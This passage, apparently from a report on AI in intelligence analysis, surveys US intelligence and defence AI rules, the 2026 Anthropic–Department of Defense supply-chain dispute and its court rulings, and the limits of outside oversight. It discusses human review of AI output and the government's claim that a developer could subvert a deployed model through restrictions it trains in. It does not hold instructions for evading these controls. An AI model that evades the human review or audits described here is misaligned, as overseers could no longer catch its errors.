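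Agents could also help prevent another strike like the one on Minab. An agent could compare every listed target with recent images, search for signs of a school or hospital, and look for analysts' notes that never reached the database. This would be useful even with many false alarms, as long as someone had to resolve each warning before the target could stay on the list. In the Minab case, according to CNN's sources, the software gave warnings and officials bypassed them.

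## Rules, contracts and oversight

US intelligence agencies have written rules for using AI in analysis but mostly check their own compliance. Defence rules cover weapons in more detail than analysis. The main legal dispute of 2026, between the Department of Defense and Anthropic, concerned two limits that hardly affected analysis.

### The rules for US intelligence

The main rule is Intelligence Community Directive 505, published as ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). ODNI signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. The original version, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the Intelligence Community's diversity chief a role in dealing with bias. ODNI removed that role after Trump ended federal diversity programmes, but kept the provisions on analysis:

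- Staff remain responsible for analysis and decisions that draw on AI.
- They must be able to review, challenge and reject what the AI recommends.
- Recipients must be told, for example by a watermark, if AI produced or substantially influenced the material, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it.
- Agencies must audit their AI periodically and list each model in a central registry.
- Where relevant, the tools must let analysts meet Directive 203 and the sourcing rules.

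These provisions set no minimum review time or maximum error rate. The labelling rule also leaves unclear whether AI has "substantially influenced" an assessment if an analyst reads an AI summary of 50 reports and then writes every sentence unaided.

Most of Directive 505 does not apply to free public AI tools that an agency has not modified and uses on the same terms as everyone else. So an analyst who asks a free chatbot about A's published military doctrine may not have to label the answer under it, though Directive 203 still applies to the finished assessment.

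Each agency's chief AI officer oversees its AI tools. Agencies can waive the minimum risk-management practices, but must normally report each waiver within three days to the Intelligence Community's chief AI officer, who passes the report to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. The directive takes those minimum practices from a memorandum and framework that the Biden administration issued in October 2024, so a later president could weaken them without rewriting the directive.

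The U.S. Code's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* requires the Director to set policies on evaluating and auditing models and to review them every year. In December 2025 Congress added a duty to set testing standards in proportion to risk. The law lists machine translation, object detection and object recognition as example uses to test. It does not mention drafting or forecasting, which are harder to test because there may be no agreed right answer. Agency heads must also track how well their AI performs, but these provisions do not require them to publish the results.

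The 2025 law adds that the new testing provisions do not authorise officials to direct a vendor to make a model favour a particular viewpoint. This is weaker than a ban, but it is relevant to politicisation because a slanted model could influence thousands of assessments without anyone pressuring an analyst.

### The rules for US defence

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 required every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use". It also called for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and described moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. By comparison, Microsoft spent 18 months putting GPT-4 on a top-secret network. A 30-day deadline leaves little time to discover flaws such as poor translation of a certain dialect.

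Requiring analysis to be lawful does not set a demanding standard. The laws of war require attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets, but they do not specify how carefully an officer must read an AI summary.

The department tests models before using them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department and cloud providers test the security of each new version of Claude. They also give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. This is a sensible design, but without published results outsiders cannot tell how often Claude failed.

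Meanwhile, the department has reduced its independent checks. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that would roughly halve the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which assesses whether major military systems work under realistic conditions. Its staff might discover that a tool repeats outdated labels. According to senators, Hegseth also cut civilian-harm staff, who might notice that a building labeled as military is now a school.

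The bipartisan bill on lethal AI weapons would help with the second problem by requiring commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. It would not cover a political assessment of whether one state will attack another. Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, does not cover such assessments either.

### How the Anthropic dispute developed

A supplier's contract can forbid uses that the law allows. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under looser terms than those for commercial customers. By January 2026 those terms permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US defence department did not at first treat these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility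 clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, while discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If he refused, Hegseth said, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both essential and a danger to national security.

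Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Department of Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The air war against Iran began a day later, while Claude was still part of the Maven Smart System.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the four-page case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The talks failed, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. It filed in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

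| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | 2018 supply-chain security act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: exclusion lawful, by 2–1 |

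In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on a lack of trust in the company. Lin noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model, and that the NSA, part of the Department of Defense, had reportedly begun using it. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

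The other court, the D.C. Circuit, reached a different result under the broader law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority held that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a risk, because Anthropic trains restrictions into it. The company's motives did not matter because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits the government disliked.

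On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the court had acted by then, the department's exclusion of Claude was still in force in early December, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

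### The companies that replaced Anthropic

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Michael told reporters that by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, and that it had finished moving Maven months earlier. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael was defending his own decision and gave no measurements. Speed and popularity also don't show whether the new models make fewer mistakes in intelligence summaries.

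OpenAI accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes. The contract language it published barred using them to direct autonomous weapons independently, or to make other high-stakes decisions, where law or department policy requires human control or approval. These limits depend largely on rules the department can change, whereas Anthropic's two prohibitions would have stayed the same. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he was criticising a direct competitor.

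### Who should set the limits

The government argued that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how the military uses its tools. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, objected to a supplier having a "private veto over lawful operations" after its product is embedded in military systems (AFPI). An officer cannot wait mid-operation for a company to decide whether its terms allow the next step.

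The department offered two examples. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company for permission for an exception to either limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

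Anthropic argued for limits on Claude's use in weapons mainly because Claude was not reliable enough. Amodei said the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. A developer may well know of weaknesses that a customer has not found. The department could test whether Claude is reliable enough by giving it simulated targets and counting its mistakes, and the case for the limit would weaken as models improved.

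Anthropic based its surveillance limit more on a view about the law, arguing that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways existing laws did not anticipate. Better models would not remove that objection and might strengthen it. But the government can reply that updating the law is Congress's job, not a supplier's.

The courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic had. Lin found no dispute that the company could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model already in use. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the limits in its contract. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the next version, because the department would eventually need one and Anthropic would train it. Relying on Anthropic for new versions is a good reason to have several suppliers, and Lin agreed that the department could choose whichever it liked, but it is much weaker evidence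 that Anthropic would sabotage a model.

Neither limit prohibited ordinary foreign intelligence analysis in which a human made the decisions. Claude could summarise intercepts about a foreign army or list possible targets for an officer to approve. The limit on autonomous warfare would apply only if the system could select and attack targets without a person.

The surveillance limit is more relevant to analysis, because having a person make the final decision does not make mass surveillance acceptable. Suppose an analyst asks a model to search purchased location data for everyone in the United States who visited A's embassy, then build a profile of each person. Anthropic could reasonably object even if the analyst read every profile. A brief by two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), addressed this kind of danger by describing how much data the department and other agencies collect.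 Directive 505 leaves detailed rules on using AI to analyse Americans' data to separate guidance.

### Exemptions in Britain and the European Union

The EU's AI Act is the broadest AI law in force in Europe, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies even if a private company supplies the system, though the Act could apply if a police force used the same product to fight ordinary crime. The Act therefore gives an analyst at a European intelligence service little protection against a poor tool, but national laws may still apply.

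Britain has no equivalent general AI law. A separate part of the Data Protection Act 2018 covers its intelligence agencies and allows them to set aside many of that part's principles and individual rights when national security requires it. One of those rights restricts significant decisions that software alone makes about a person. It would rarely apply to analysis anyway, because an analyst normally approves the result, however briefly. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the agencies, so nobody can use it to request their test results.

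Britain has outside inspectors with access to secret material. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office reviews warrants for the most intrusive surveillance and inspects how agencies handle the data. An independent tribunal hears complaints and can examine secret evidence. These bodies are well placed to find out whether an agency unlawfully put someone's messages into an AI system, but less likely to find out whether the system's summary left out an important report.

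### What governments have agreed internationally

No global treaty governs the use of AI in intelligence analysis. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of military AI systems. The resolution covers more than weapons, but it is not binding and sets no standard for reviewing an AI-drafted assessment.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced more detailed commitments, which are also non-binding. The 2024 declaration from Seoul called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. "Informing" could include a model's warning that another country is preparing to launch missiles. China did not endorse the declaration. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final declaration, and the United States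 and China did not sign.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

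The United States and China have previously put a narrower commitment in writing. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024, both governments' accounts of the meeting said that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover many more decisions but is harder to hold anyone to. Even if it were put in writing, an officer who spends two minutes approving a model's draft could count as "involved".

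### What outsiders can find out

The Anthropic case shows that a lawsuit can reveal secret practices. It made public how the department tested the system, that the company had no access to prompts, and how weak the original grounds for the designation were. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record that explained how Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. But the case was about whether the department could trust a supplier, so it revealed little about how accurate Claude's intelligence summaries were.

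Oversight by courts also depends on someone being able to sue. Anthropic knew about its designation and could show that it had lost business, but a person wrongly described as a militant in an AI-assisted assessment would probably never learn that the assessment exists. Judges may defer to the government during a war. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, partly because it did not want to manage military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

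Legislators can ask for secret information without waiting for a lawsuit, but may receive little of substance. Section 3252 requires the defence secretary to explain a designation to congressional committees. The law allows a designation only if no less drastic measure is reasonably available, but Hegseth did not say in his letters about Anthropic which such measures the department had considered. Members may have learned more in classified briefings, but secrecy would limit how much they could tell voters.

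Inspectors general are better placed to judge the tools because they work inside the government and can examine its records. The Department of Defense's inspector general has already reported publicly on the loss of funding for civilian-protection programmes. An inspector could check a sample of AI-assisted assessments for errors and omissions, and publish the rates without naming any source. Directive 505 should make this easier, because it requires auditable tools and traceable data. However, its audit provision guarantees only that an agency's own staff can review the results.

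Journalists can obtain some records too. The Intercept sued for documents on the military's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Contracts can show what the government bought and on what terms, but usually not whether an analyst relied on it for a particular judgment.

Agencies could publish more without exposing their sources. ODNI has for years released annual statistics on some kinds of surveillance. It could also report how many finished assessments carried an AI label, how many waivers agencies issued under Directive 505, and how often audits found serious errors. A rise in waivers or errors would give Congress a reason to investigate, even if the assessments stayed secret.
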